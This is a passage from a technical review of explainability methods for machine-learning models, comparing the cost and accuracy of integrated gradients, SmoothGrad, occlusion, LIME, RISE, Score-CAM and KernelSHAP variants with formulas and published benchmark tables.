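Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, place the steps once per model instead of once per image. They estimated where the gradient changes fastest from 200 photographs with 128 steps each, then used the resulting positions for all of the roughly 40,000 ImageNet photographs that InceptionV3 classified correctly. That preparation takes 25,600 gradients, or less than one per photograph. They also tested Blur IG, a variant that goes from a blurred image to a sharp one. The table gives the completeness gap as a percentage of the difference in output:

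| Steps | Integrated gradients, equal steps | Integrated gradients, optimised | Blur IG, equal steps | Blur IG, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71% | 40% | 89% | 27% |
| 32 | 37% | 22% | 55% | 12% |
| 64 | 17% | 12% | 27% | 6% |
| 128 | 7% | 7% | 11% | 4% |

For Blur IG, 16 well-placed steps were as good as 64 equal ones. For ordinary integrated gradients, good placement reduced the number of steps needed by at most about half, and at 128 steps there was no reduction. Even 128 equal steps missed the 5% target on average, so Captum's default of 50 may well be too few for a network like this one, although Captum uses a different integration rule.

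Guided IG, another variant, chooses each step based on the gradients it has just computed. Its gap was still 61% at 128 steps, and optimising the positions hardly helped. Bhat and Raychowdhury note that it also has to process one point at a time on a GPU, whereas ordinary integrated gradients can process many in parallel.

The integral can be computed exactly for some networks. If every layer is linear or piecewise linear, software can find all the bends along the line and treat each straight piece separately, but according to Swain and Singhi this takes about 14,000 gradients per image for large models. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces each ReLU in a graph neural network with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is a learned number. With four such blocks, the gradient along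 the line is a polynomial of degree at most 15, which eight Gauss–Legendre points integrate exactly. In the paper's tests, the gap fell to rounding error at eight points.

Their networks were within one percentage point of the accuracy of standard networks on four of five datasets and slightly more accurate on the fifth, but they needed more training on most of the datasets. Like removing the biases, this approach only helps someone who can choose the network before training it.

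### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

SmoothGrad's map is the average gradient over $N$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla F(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced *SmoothGrad*, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, because a gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical. They followed one pixel's gradient along a line from a photograph to an indistinguishable copy and found large swings. An average over the neighbourhood should therefore be more meaningful than the gradient at any one point. They judged the maps by eye and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

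If the $N$ copies are independent, each score typically differs from its target by about $s/\sqrt{N}$, its standard error, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gradient across copies. Halving this error takes four times as many passes, as with KernelSHAP.

For the function that bends at $x = 1$, a noisy copy of the input $x = 1.1$ with $\sigma = 0.2$ falls below the bend, where the gradient is 1, with probability 0.309. Otherwise the gradient is 0, so the average that SmoothGrad estimates is 0.309. The standard error is 0.065 with 50 copies and 0.033 with 200. Smoothing removes small fluctuations in the gradient but doesn't help far inside a flat region. At $x = 2$, for example, the bend is five standard deviations away, so SmoothGrad gives 0 in practice, as the plain gradient does.

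VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but scores each feature by the variance of its gradients instead of their mean. Xplique's *VarGrad* page gives the formula as

$$\hat V_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(g_{ij} - \bar g_i\bigr)^2$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the gradient for feature $i$ in copy $j$ and $\bar g_i$ is the mean over the copies. In the example its target is $0.309 \times 0.691 = 0.213$. A program that has computed SmoothGrad can get VarGrad without any more passes. The second map also shows how precise the first one is, since $\sqrt{\hat V_i / N}$ estimates SmoothGrad's standard error for feature $i$. Captum's *NoiseTunnel*, the tool that adds the noise, lists a default of five copies, which gives about three times the standard error of the 50 that Smilkov and colleagues settled on.

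SmoothGrad and integrated gradients estimate different quantities, so averaging more noisy copies can't make the two agree. Myana and colleagues compared six methods, including these two, on six image classifiers by restoring pixels in order of their saliency scores and tracking the model's confidence. SmoothGrad used 50 gradients per map and integrated gradients used 200. SmoothGrad scored lowest of the six on every classifier. On ResNet101, it scored 0.18 and integrated gradients scored 0.40, where higher is better.

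### GradientSHAP and the two kinds of error

GradientSHAP, also known as expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Doing this directly would take $m$ gradients for each baseline. Drawing both the baseline $x'$ and the fraction $\alpha$ at random takes only one gradient per draw:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\!\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

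*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced the method partly to avoid choosing a single baseline, though the user must still choose the reference set. Because the target is an average over random draws, a program can estimate it in small batches, even during training. Captum also adds random noise to the input on each draw.

With the single baseline 0, no added noise and input 2, each GradientSHAP draw on the function with a bend gives 2 or 0 with equal probability. The average is 1, which is the correct score, and the standard deviation is also 1. The standard error is therefore 0.14 with 50 draws and 0.07 with 200. Integrated gradients with 50 end-of-step points was off by 0.04 on the same function, and GradientSHAP would need 625 draws to reach a standard error of 0.04. Random sampling makes more sense when there are many baselines.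 The code example in PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* uses only four draws, which would give a standard error of 0.5 here, half the size of the score.

Two GradientSHAP runs with 50 draws would typically differ by about 0.2, so repeating the run reveals the sampling error, and averaging the runs reduces it. Integrated gradients gives 0.96 every time, so repeating and averaging don't help with step error. To detect it, the user has to check the completeness gap or change $m$.

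### Nested averages and uncertainty gating

Smilkov and colleagues combined SmoothGrad with integrated gradients by averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of an image, and found the maps visually clearer. With $N$ noisy copies and $m$ steps for each, a map takes $N \times m$ gradients. Captum has a code example with ten noisy copies, which takes 500 gradients per image at the default of 50 steps.

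*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) used 50 noisy copies with 50 steps each, or 2,500 gradients per map.

Using several baselines multiplies the cost in the same way, but the number of steps can vary between baselines. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of uncertainty in language models, used 128 baselines in its final calculation, with 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradients, 28% of the number needed for 2,048 steps at every baseline. Earlier calculations and checks added to that total.

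Mikriukov and colleagues propose using epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, to decide how much computation to use for explaining each input. They measure it by how much predictions vary across the trees of a random forest, or across 50 forward passes of a neural network with random units switched off. Inputs with low uncertainty would go to a faster explainer and the rest to a slower one. If 10% of inputs got the 2,500-gradient method and the others got plain integrated gradients with 50 steps, each map would take an average of 295 gradients, plus the 50 forward passes.

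They didn't measure the results of this routing. Their experiments tested a simpler policy, which is to leave the most uncertain inputs unexplained. They added noise to the inputs and compared the order of the features before and after, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the average for all inputs and for the less uncertain half:

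| Dataset | TreeSHAP, all | TreeSHAP, half | LIME, all | LIME, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Dry beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

Skipping half the inputs cut the estimated computation to 50% for TreeSHAP on a random forest and 51% for LIME on a neural network. The extra 1% comes from measuring uncertainty, which takes 50 passes compared with LIME's 5,000. Mikriukov and colleagues say that skipping inputs didn't lower quality, but LIME's stability on the wine data fell slightly. For rice, every TreeSHAP explanation in the retained half counted as stable ($\tau$ of at least 0.7), but the skipped half contained 43% of all the stable explanations.

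The study also reports a rank correlation of −1 between uncertainty and the stability of integrated gradients on photographs of tomato leaves, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it was calculated from averages at seven noise levels. More noise raises uncertainty and also changes the maps, so the correlation will be −1 as long as average uncertainty rises and average stability falls with each increase in noise. More convincingly, when tabular inputs were compared at the same noise level, TreeSHAP explanations were clearly least stable for the most uncertain third of inputs on all three datasets.

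That result also raises a doubt about routing. TreeSHAP computes its values exactly, so the instability in those explanations must come from the forest's predictions changing irregularly around those inputs, not from too few samples. Running more passes on the same target wouldn't remove it. Averaging over noisy copies of the input might give a steadier map, but it would measure a different property of the model.

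## Methods that mask parts of the input

Masking methods hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. Unlike the gradient methods in the last two sections, most of them don't need access to the model's internals, but they need hundreds or thousands of forward passes to produce one map.

### Occlusion slides a patch across the image

Occlusion moves a square patch of a single colour, such as black, across the image step by step and scores each position by the drop in the model's output. Suppose the image is $W$ pixels on each side, the patch is $p$ pixels on each side, and the stride, the distance the patch moves each time, is $s$ pixels. The number of positions is then

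$$N = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{W-p}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For a 224-pixel image with a 29-pixel patch and a stride of 3, the patch has $195/3 + 1 = 66$ positions along each side, or 4,356 in total. Each position takes one forward pass, and one more pass on the unmasked image gives the output to compare with. A plain gradient map takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so this map takes over 2,000 times as much.

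Increasing the stride cuts the cost quickly, because the number of positions falls with the square of the stride:

| Stride | Positions along each side | Forward passes | Pixels missed at the far edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 38,416 | 0 |
| 3 | 66 | 4,356 | 0 |
| 6 | 33 | 1,089 | 3 |
| 15 | 14 | 196 | 0 |
| 29 | 7 | 49 | 21 |

With a stride of 3, about 93 different patches cover a typical pixel, and a program can average their scores. With a stride of 29, at most one patch covers each pixel, so the map is a 7 by 7 grid. Unless the software pads the image, the patches also miss a 21-pixel-wide strip along two edges, or 18% of the image.

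Occlusion is deterministic because it uses no random numbers. It removes one region at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears twice, as in the earlier example where two redundant inputs both scored 0.

### LIME masks random combinations

LIME hides several regions at once. For a photograph, it works in three stages, and only the middle one uses the model:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels.
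2. LIME switches superpixels on and off at random and runs the model on each of the resulting images.
3. LIME fits a weighted linear regression, called the surrogate, to the outputs.

Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if sample $i$ contains superpixel $j$ and 0 if not, and let $y_i$ be the model's output for that sample. The regression finds the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \Bigl(y_i - \theta_0 - \sum_j \theta_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2, \qquad \lambda_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\kappa^2}\right)$$

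Here $d_i$ is the distance between sample $i$ and the original input, and $\kappa$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The score of superpixel $j$ is $\theta_j$. By default, LIME's software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients.

In that example, the output is 1 if either input is present and 0 if both are absent. A regression on all four combinations, weighted equally and with no penalty, gives each input a score of 1/2, the same score DeepLIFT gave.

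For a large network, essentially all of LIME's computation is in its $N$ forward passes, one per sample. Fitting the linear model with $k$ superpixels takes roughly $Nk^2$ multiplications, or 2.5 million for 1,000 samples and 50 superpixels, while a single forward pass through VGG-16 takes 15.5 billion.

Those passes can be slow even when the model is small. DHIS2's *explain-lime Command Reference*, the manual for a tool that explains health forecasts, warns that 300 calls can take minutes if each one starts a separate program. It suggests reducing the number of samples to 100 to 150, about two or three times the number of features, and accepting more variation. A regression with 50 coefficients and a constant needs at least 51 samples to have a unique solution, so the number can't go much lower.

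### RISE averages its masks

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) also hides random combinations of regions, but it uses neither superpixels nor a regression. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start each mask as a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability. They enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with smooth transitions between the cells and cut out a 224 by 224 piece at a random position. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens some regions and leaves others visible. If $M_i(u)$ is the value of mask $i$ at pixel $u$, the pixel's score is

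$$\phi(u) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(u)$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value, here 0.5. If the masks held only zeros and ones, the target would be the model's average output when pixel $u$ is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

Each mask takes one forward pass. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by trial, using 4,000 for the image classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. The coarse grid helps reduce the number of masks needed because it has only $2^{49}$ possible patterns. Masking every pixel independently would allow $2^{50176}$ patterns and require more samples for a good estimate.

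Unlike occlusion and LIME scores, RISE scores aren't differences. For a model that ignored the image and always returned 0.7, the target score would be 0.7 at every pixel, so only the contrast between pixels is informative. The estimated map would still vary between pixels, because by chance some are visible in more masks than others. With 4,000 masks, this alone gives a standard error of up to 0.011 per pixel. Dividing by each pixel's actual average visibility, instead of the expected 0.5, would remove this part of the error.

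Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with other methods on ResNet50 using two tests. The deletion test works like the patch-removal test described earlier, but removes pixels instead of patches, so lower is better. The insertion test restores pixels to a blurred image in order of their scores, so higher is better.

| Method | Masked images per map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.123 | 0.677 |
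| Occlusion, 64-pixel patch, stride 8 | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best on both tests but used eight times as many passes as LIME. Occlusion did worse than Grad-CAM despite needing far more computation. The tests may favour masking methods, because the tests also work by hiding parts of the image.

### Score-CAM takes its masks from the network

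Score-CAM doesn't draw masks at random. It uses the channels of a late convolutional layer, the same grids that Grad-CAM combines. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, run the network once to get the channels, enlarge each one to the size of the image, and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1. They then multiply the image by each channel in turn and run the network on the result. If $S_k$ is the class score for the image masked with channel $k$, minus the score for a baseline image, the weight of that channel is

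$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Score-CAM's map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to 0. The method needs one forward pass to get the channels, plus one to score each channel. That makes 513 passes for VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 channels, and 2,049 for ResNet50, which has 2,048 channels at the end of its last block. The published algorithm also runs the baseline, but a program can skip that pass, because subtracting the same number from every score $S_k$ doesn't change the weights.

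The number of passes depends on the network and the layer, so the user can't trade precision for time as with RISE, but Score-CAM is deterministic. For each of 2,000 photographs, Wang and colleagues used the saliency map to select half the pixels and ran VGG16 on only those. The class score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM, 47.0% with RISE and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. On this test, the extra passes of Score-CAM made the drop much smaller than Grad-CAM's, while those of RISE barely reduced it.

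### Meaningful Perturbation searches for one mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest region whose removal makes the network lose confidence in the class. Their mask $m$ is 1 where the image stays as it is and 0 where they blur it heavily. In its basic form, the search minimises

$$\lambda \sum_u \bigl(1 - m(u)\bigr) + f\bigl(\Phi(x; m)\bigr)$$

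where $\Phi(x; m)$ is the partly blurred image, $f$ is the probability of the class and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for blurring a larger area. The finished mask is the saliency map, with low values marking the pixels that mattered.

Fong and Vedaldi's method adjusts the mask by gradient descent for 300 steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. That is about as much computation as 600 forward passes, not counting a few more to find a starting mask. LIME with 5,000 samples, each taking one forward pass, needs roughly eight times as much computation. Fong and Vedaldi compare the number of steps with the number of samples, which suggests a 17-fold difference because it leaves out the backward passes.

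The basic search can find patterns that confuse the network instead of hiding the object. For a photograph of a cup, the mask developed structured swirls along the rim. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi use a coarse 28 by 28 mask, penalise abrupt changes in it, and randomly shift it by a few pixels at each step. Because the shifts are random, runs with different seeds can produce different masks.

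### What each method needs from the model

Despite the words "black boxes" in its title, Fong and Vedaldi's paper describes a method that needs gradients. Score-CAM doesn't, but it needs the values inside one layer. The other three methods need only the model's outputs:

| Method | What it hides | Passes for one map | Random? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One patch at a time | 1 per position, plus 1 | No | Outputs |
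| LIME | Random sets of superpixels | 1 per sample | Yes | Outputs |
| RISE | Random smooth regions | 1 per mask | Yes | Outputs |
| Score-CAM | Regions where a channel is weak | 1 per channel, plus 1 | No | Outputs and one layer |
| Meaningful Perturbation | A region found by search | 300 forward, 300 backward | Yes | Gradients |

Because the method needs only a model's outputs, the same code can explain a neural network, a random forest or a model on someone else's server. KernelSHAP, which also masks random combinations of features, has the same advantage. RISE can also explain outputs other than class scores. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to an image captioning model, with the probability of the next word as $f$, and produced separate maps for the words "horse" and "carriage" in a street scene.

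Masking methods can often explain many classes at once with little extra computation. A classifier returns a score for every class on each forward pass, and the masks in occlusion, LIME, RISE and Score-CAM don't depend on the class. The 8,000 passes that RISE uses for ResNet50 therefore give maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, an average of eight passes per map. LIME needs a new regression for each class but no new passes. Meaningful Perturbation has to repeat its search for each class because each mask is specific to one class.

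### Run times on Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) timed occlusion, RISE and LIME on neural networks that play Atari games from images of 84 by 84 pixels. They used one GTX TITAN X graphics card and averaged each time over ten game states. The card is old, so the ratios between the times are more useful than the times themselves.

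LIME appears in the table once for each of three algorithms that divide the image into superpixels (SLIC, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb). The pass counts for occlusion are for a patch that moves by its own width at each step, so a one-pixel patch has $84^2 = 7{,}056$ positions.

| Method and setting | Forward passes | Seconds per map | Milliseconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 1-pixel patch | 7,056 | 10.94 | 1.6 |
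| Occlusion, 2-pixel patch | 1,764 | 2.80 | 1.6 |
| RISE, 3,000 masks | 3,000 | 5.09 | 1.7 |
| RISE, 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| LIME, SLIC | 3,000 | 3.13 | 1.0 |
| LIME, Quickshift | 3,000 | 11.38 | 3.8 |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 2,000 | 22.03 | 11.0 |

For occlusion and RISE, the time is almost exactly proportional to the number of passes. For LIME, the time per pass varies more than tenfold, which Huber and colleagues attribute to the number of superpixels. This number was especially hard to control with Felzenszwalb. With the slowest settings, LIME took 3.87 seconds with SLIC, 12.50 with Quickshift and 33.64 with Felzenszwalb.

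Most of this difference must come from building the masked image for each sample and including it in the regression. Segmentation happens once per map, so if it were the slow part, using fewer samples would save little time. But with the same Quickshift settings, 2,500 samples took 9.57 seconds and 3,000 took 11.38, which is 3.8 milliseconds per sample in both cases. The network also does the same work on each sample however many superpixels there are. No setting used more than 3,000 samples, and 3,000 passes take about 5 seconds at the rate for occlusion, so at least 28 of the 33.64 seconds were probably overhead.

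How a method hides a region also affects its running time. Huber and colleagues timed Noise Sensitivity, which blurs small circles instead of painting over squares. With a radius of 1 pixel it took 22.84 seconds, about twice as long as occlusion with a one-pixel patch. If it visited the same 7,056 positions, blurring took about as long as running the network. These game-playing networks are tiny compared with VGG-16, so the blurring overhead would probably be a smaller share of the time for a large image classifier.

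Huber and colleagues had to limit the computation in their main experiment, which covered 1,000 states in each of four games, so they used the best settings that took no more than three seconds per map. For RISE, that setting used 1,000 masks and scored 2.66 on their version of the insertion test, compared with 3.21 for the best setting with 3,000 masks.

### Choosing LIME's samples by design

When each model evaluation is slow, the obvious way to speed up LIME is to choose more informative samples. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME variants, lists several that change the sampling. For example, US-LIME generates a pool of samples and concentrates on those near the boundary between two predicted classes, while S-LIME estimates how many samples are needed for a stable explanation.

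*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) uses optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that plans a limited number of measurements to give as much information as possible. The paper works with tabular data, for which LIME draws new values for every column from a normal distribution. Many of these random rows land so far from the input that they get almost no weight in the regression, but the model still has to evaluate them. If LIME centres the samples on the input, scales each column to a standard deviation of 1 and uses a kernel width of 1/4, about 45% of the samples get a weight below 0.01 with one column, and 75% do with two.

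Green LIME chooses where to sample before it runs the model. Points far from the input determine the slope of a line more precisely than nearby points, but they get less weight. Green LIME balances these two effects by minimising the determinant of the error matrix of the regression coefficients, a criterion called D-optimality. This gives a few support points placed symmetrically around the input. With two columns and a kernel width of 1/4, there are four support points, each with a weight of about 1/8.

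Evaluating the model twice at the same point would give the same output, so Green LIME fills the rest of the sample with points very close to the support points. In the example with two columns, a sample of 500 consists of the input, the four support points and 495 slightly shifted copies of the support points.

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, tests Green LIME on a one-input polynomial. Stadler and colleagues explained the polynomial at 11 points with both LIME and Green LIME, using 10 samples per explanation and 100 runs at each point. They measured the squared difference between the fitted line and the polynomial, giving more weight to values near the point being explained. Green LIME had a lower error at 10 of the 11 points. The reduction ranged from almost nothing to 21% and was below 3% at five of them. At the last point, on the edge of the range, its error was 35%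 higher. Errors were largest there, so Green LIME's average error over all 11 points was 8% higher than LIME's.

The results for the direction of the effect are stronger. Stadler and colleagues also report the weighted correlation between the fitted line and the polynomial. With a single input, this correlation doesn't depend on the line's steepness, but its sign flips when the slope is reversed, so LIME's average correlations reflect how often it got the direction wrong. At the first point, LIME averaged 0.74 and Green LIME averaged 0.998, which implies that LIME's line sloped the wrong way in 13 of the 100 runs. At the sixth point, the averages were 0.39 and 0.96, which implies about 30 such runs. Green LIME averaged at least 0.94 at every point.

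Green LIME moves the samples, which can change the quantity being estimated as well as the precision of the estimate. Sarpong and Commey treat the distribution of perturbations as one of the choices that define an attribution. Where the model is curved, a line fitted near two support points can differ from one fitted to samples spread over the whole neighbourhood, even with unlimited samples.

Stadler and colleagues say that their approach significantly reduces the number of model evaluations, but their experiment doesn't measure this reduction, because both methods used 10 evaluations. Measuring it would require testing how many random samples LIME needs to match Green LIME, preferably on a model with many features. They also set the kernel width for each point using a procedure that runs LIME repeatedly. They acknowledge that this would be inappropriate for a computationally demanding model,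 which is the kind Green LIME is for.

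## Shapley-style methods and the cost of estimating them

KernelSHAP masks features as LIME and RISE do, but it estimates the Shapley value, which has no kernel width or mask size to choose. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all $d!$ orders in which the $d$ features can be added. Twelve features can be added in 479 million orders, but these orders share the same $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ coalitions $S$, so a program that stores its results only has to compute each output $v(S)$ once.

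Take the function $f = x_1x_2 + x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0. It has eight coalitions:

| Features present | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Adding feature 3 always raises the output by 1, so its Shapley value is 1. Adding feature 1 raises the output by 1 if feature 2 is already present and by 0 if not. Feature 2 comes before feature 1 in half of the orders, so feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.5, and by the same argument so does feature 2. The three values add up to 2, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

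### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling averages each feature's contribution over a few random orders instead of all of them. In the order 1, 2, 3, feature 1 adds 0, feature 2 adds 1 and feature 3 adds 1. With this order alone, the scores for features 1 and 2 are each wrong by 0.5. In the reverse order, feature 3 adds 1, feature 2 adds 0 and feature 1 adds 1. Averaging the two orders gives the exact Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

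Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that one feature order and its reverse give exact scores for any function whose interactions involve at most two features. Larger interactions need more orders. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at the same input, each feature's exact score is 1/3, but the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse give 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

Every order starts with no features and ends with all of them, so these two coalitions need only one evaluation each. An order and its reverse together require evaluating $2d$ coalitions, and each further pair adds $2d - 2$. With 12 features, 1,500 evaluations are enough for 68 pairs of orders.

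A feature that doesn't interact with any other gets its exact score from any single order, as feature 3 does in the example. Mayer and Wüthrich show that KernelSHAP lacks a related property, which they call additive recovery, so they suggest preferring permutation sampling.

### KernelSHAP fits all the scores together

In permutation sampling, each output helps to estimate at most two scores: those of the feature that has just joined and the feature that joins next. KernelSHAP uses every output to estimate all the scores, which is why it needs fewer evaluations than sampling for each feature separately, according to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced it. It finds the scores that minimise

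$$\sum_{S} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

while requiring them to add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. If the sum includes every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP solves the same problem with a sample of coalitions.

In the example, four coalitions are enough to recover the correct scores. The coalition {1} has an output of 0, which suggests a score of 0 for feature 1. The coalition {2, 3} has an output of 1, which suggests a score of 1 for feature 1, since all three scores must add up to 2. The regression gives feature 1 a score of 0.5. The coalitions {3} and {1, 2} both imply a score of 1 for feature 3, which leaves 0.5 for feature 2.

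### Pairing coalitions and choosing their sizes

Those four coalitions form two complementary pairs, in which each feature is present exactly once. Paired sampling always evaluates a coalition together with its complement. Researchers had known for years that this makes KernelSHAP more accurate, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. They split the output into two parts:

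$$v(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2} + \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2}$$

where $S^c$ is the complement of $S$. The second part is the same for a coalition and its complement, and it contributes nothing to any Shapley value. Whatever a feature adds to this part by joining one coalition, it takes away by joining the mirror-image coalition. Without pairing, this irrelevant part adds noise to the estimate. With pairing, the regression separates it out.

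Pairing doesn't help every estimator. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) study a version of KernelSHAP that takes a weighted average of the outputs instead of fitting a regression. They prove that pairing reduces its mean squared error if the product $v(S)\,v(S^c)$ is positive on average. Probabilities satisfy this condition unless every product is zero, but raw class scores may not because they can be negative.

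Another choice is how often to draw coalitions of each size. KernelSHAP usually draws them in proportion to the regression weights $w$, which favours very small and very large coalitions. With 12 features, 18% of the draws contain a single feature and 5.5% contain six, even though there are only 12 coalitions of size one and 924 of size six.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that this choice is a heuristic. A better guide is a coalition's leverage, a standard measure of how much one data point can influence a regression. Computing leverage directly requires listing all the coalitions, but they prove that the leverage of a coalition of $s$ out of $d$ features is proportional to $1/\binom{d}{s}$. Every size therefore has the same total leverage, so a program can pick a size from 1 to $d - 1$ with equal probability and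 then a random coalition of that size. With 12 features, each size gets 9.1% of the draws.

Leverage SHAP had about 50% less error on average than the KernelSHAP implementation in the widely used SHAP library. That implementation already used paired sampling and avoided many repeated draws, so the improvement was in addition to any gains from those two techniques.

Avoiding repeats matters when there are few features. A program that draws coalitions at random with replacement can still have sampling error after $2^d$ draws, because some coalitions come up several times and others never do. The SHAP library therefore starts with the smallest and largest coalitions and includes every coalition of a given size when the sample limit allows. *ShapleyOG* (2026) calls this the border trick. With 12 features and 1,500 coalitions, a program can cover all the coalitions of one to three and nine to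 eleven features. These 596 coalitions carry 71% of the total regression weight, leaving 904 for the middle sizes.

### How many coalitions are enough

Musco and Witter prove that roughly $d \log d$ coalitions are enough to bring the regression's error close to its minimum. Li and colleagues bound the error in the scores themselves. Let $C$ be the largest absolute value of the output and $\epsilon$ the acceptable total error, meaning the square root of the summed squared errors of all the scores. To stay below $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, their method needs at most

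$$M = \frac{4\,d\,D\,C^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

coalitions. For Shapley values, $D$ is 5.3 with 12 features and never exceeds $\pi^2$, so the number grows roughly in proportion to $d$. The method's memory use also grows in proportion to $d$, whereas an earlier method with a similar bound used memory proportional to $d^2$.

If the output is a probability, subtracting 0.5 from it leaves the Shapley values unchanged and makes $C$ equal to 0.5. To keep the total error below 0.1 with 95% probability, the formula then gives about 23,000 coalitions for 12 features, which is more than five times the number that exist, and about 137,000 for 50 features.

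The bound is so high because it must cover the worst possible function, one whose output jumps between its extremes from one coalition to the next. Real models are usually much smoother. For example, Patel got almost the same score for age with different seeds using only 1,500 coalitions. The bound is therefore useful for seeing how computation grows with the number of features, but not for choosing a number of samples.

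A better way to choose is to estimate the error from the run itself. Mayer and Wüthrich derive a formula for the standard deviation of KernelSHAP's scores, and a program can estimate the formula's terms from the coalitions it has already evaluated. In a test with four features, the formula closely matched the actual spread over 1,000 repeats, even with the smallest sample of 256 draws. However, four features have only 16 coalitions, so sampling would be unnecessary in practice. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, prove that formulas of this kind are accurate once the number of samples reaches about $d$ times a power of $\log d$. From then on, the mean squared error is roughly a constant divided by the number of samples.

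### Fitting interactions

That constant depends on how well the fitted function matches the model. KernelSHAP fits a sum with one term for each feature, so interactions between features become noise. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds terms for interactions, such as one that equals 1 only when features 1 and 2 are both present. It then divides each interaction's coefficient equally among its features. In the three-feature example, the pair has a coefficient of 1, so each of its features gets 0.5.

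The PolySHAP paper proves that, with paired sampling, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as a regression that includes all two-feature interactions, so adding terms for pairs is unnecessary. Interaction terms begin to change the scores only at groups of three features.

The table shows mean squared errors from the PolySHAP paper, in which all three methods used paired sampling and KernelSHAP also used leverage sampling. Output units differ between rows, so errors can only be meaningfully compared within a row.

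| Task | Features | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | PolySHAP with groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in California | 8 | 0.00017 | 0.0000055 | 0.00000004 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.00000033 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000000019 |
| Real estate values | 15 | 0.0002 | 0.000052 | 0.000000027 |
| Image classification | 9 | 0.00076 | 0.000033 | 0.000027 |
| Film review sentiment | 14 | 0.00057 | 0.0001 | 0.000075 |
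| Health survey | 79 | 0.0031 | 0.0026 | Not run |
| Crime rates | 101 | 0.64 | 0.57 | Not run |

KernelSHAP was more accurate than permutation sampling on every task, though only slightly on the two tasks with the most features. This counts against Mayer and Wüthrich's preference for permutation sampling, at least when the aim is a small average error.

PolySHAP's error was 63 to about 1,900 times smaller than KernelSHAP's on the house price, census and real estate data, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times smaller on the images and film reviews. The large gains came on random forests, for which TreeSHAP can compute the exact values without sampling, and Fumagalli, Witter and Musco used it to get the correct answers for these tasks. The models for the images and reviews were neural networks, for which sampling is harder to avoid.

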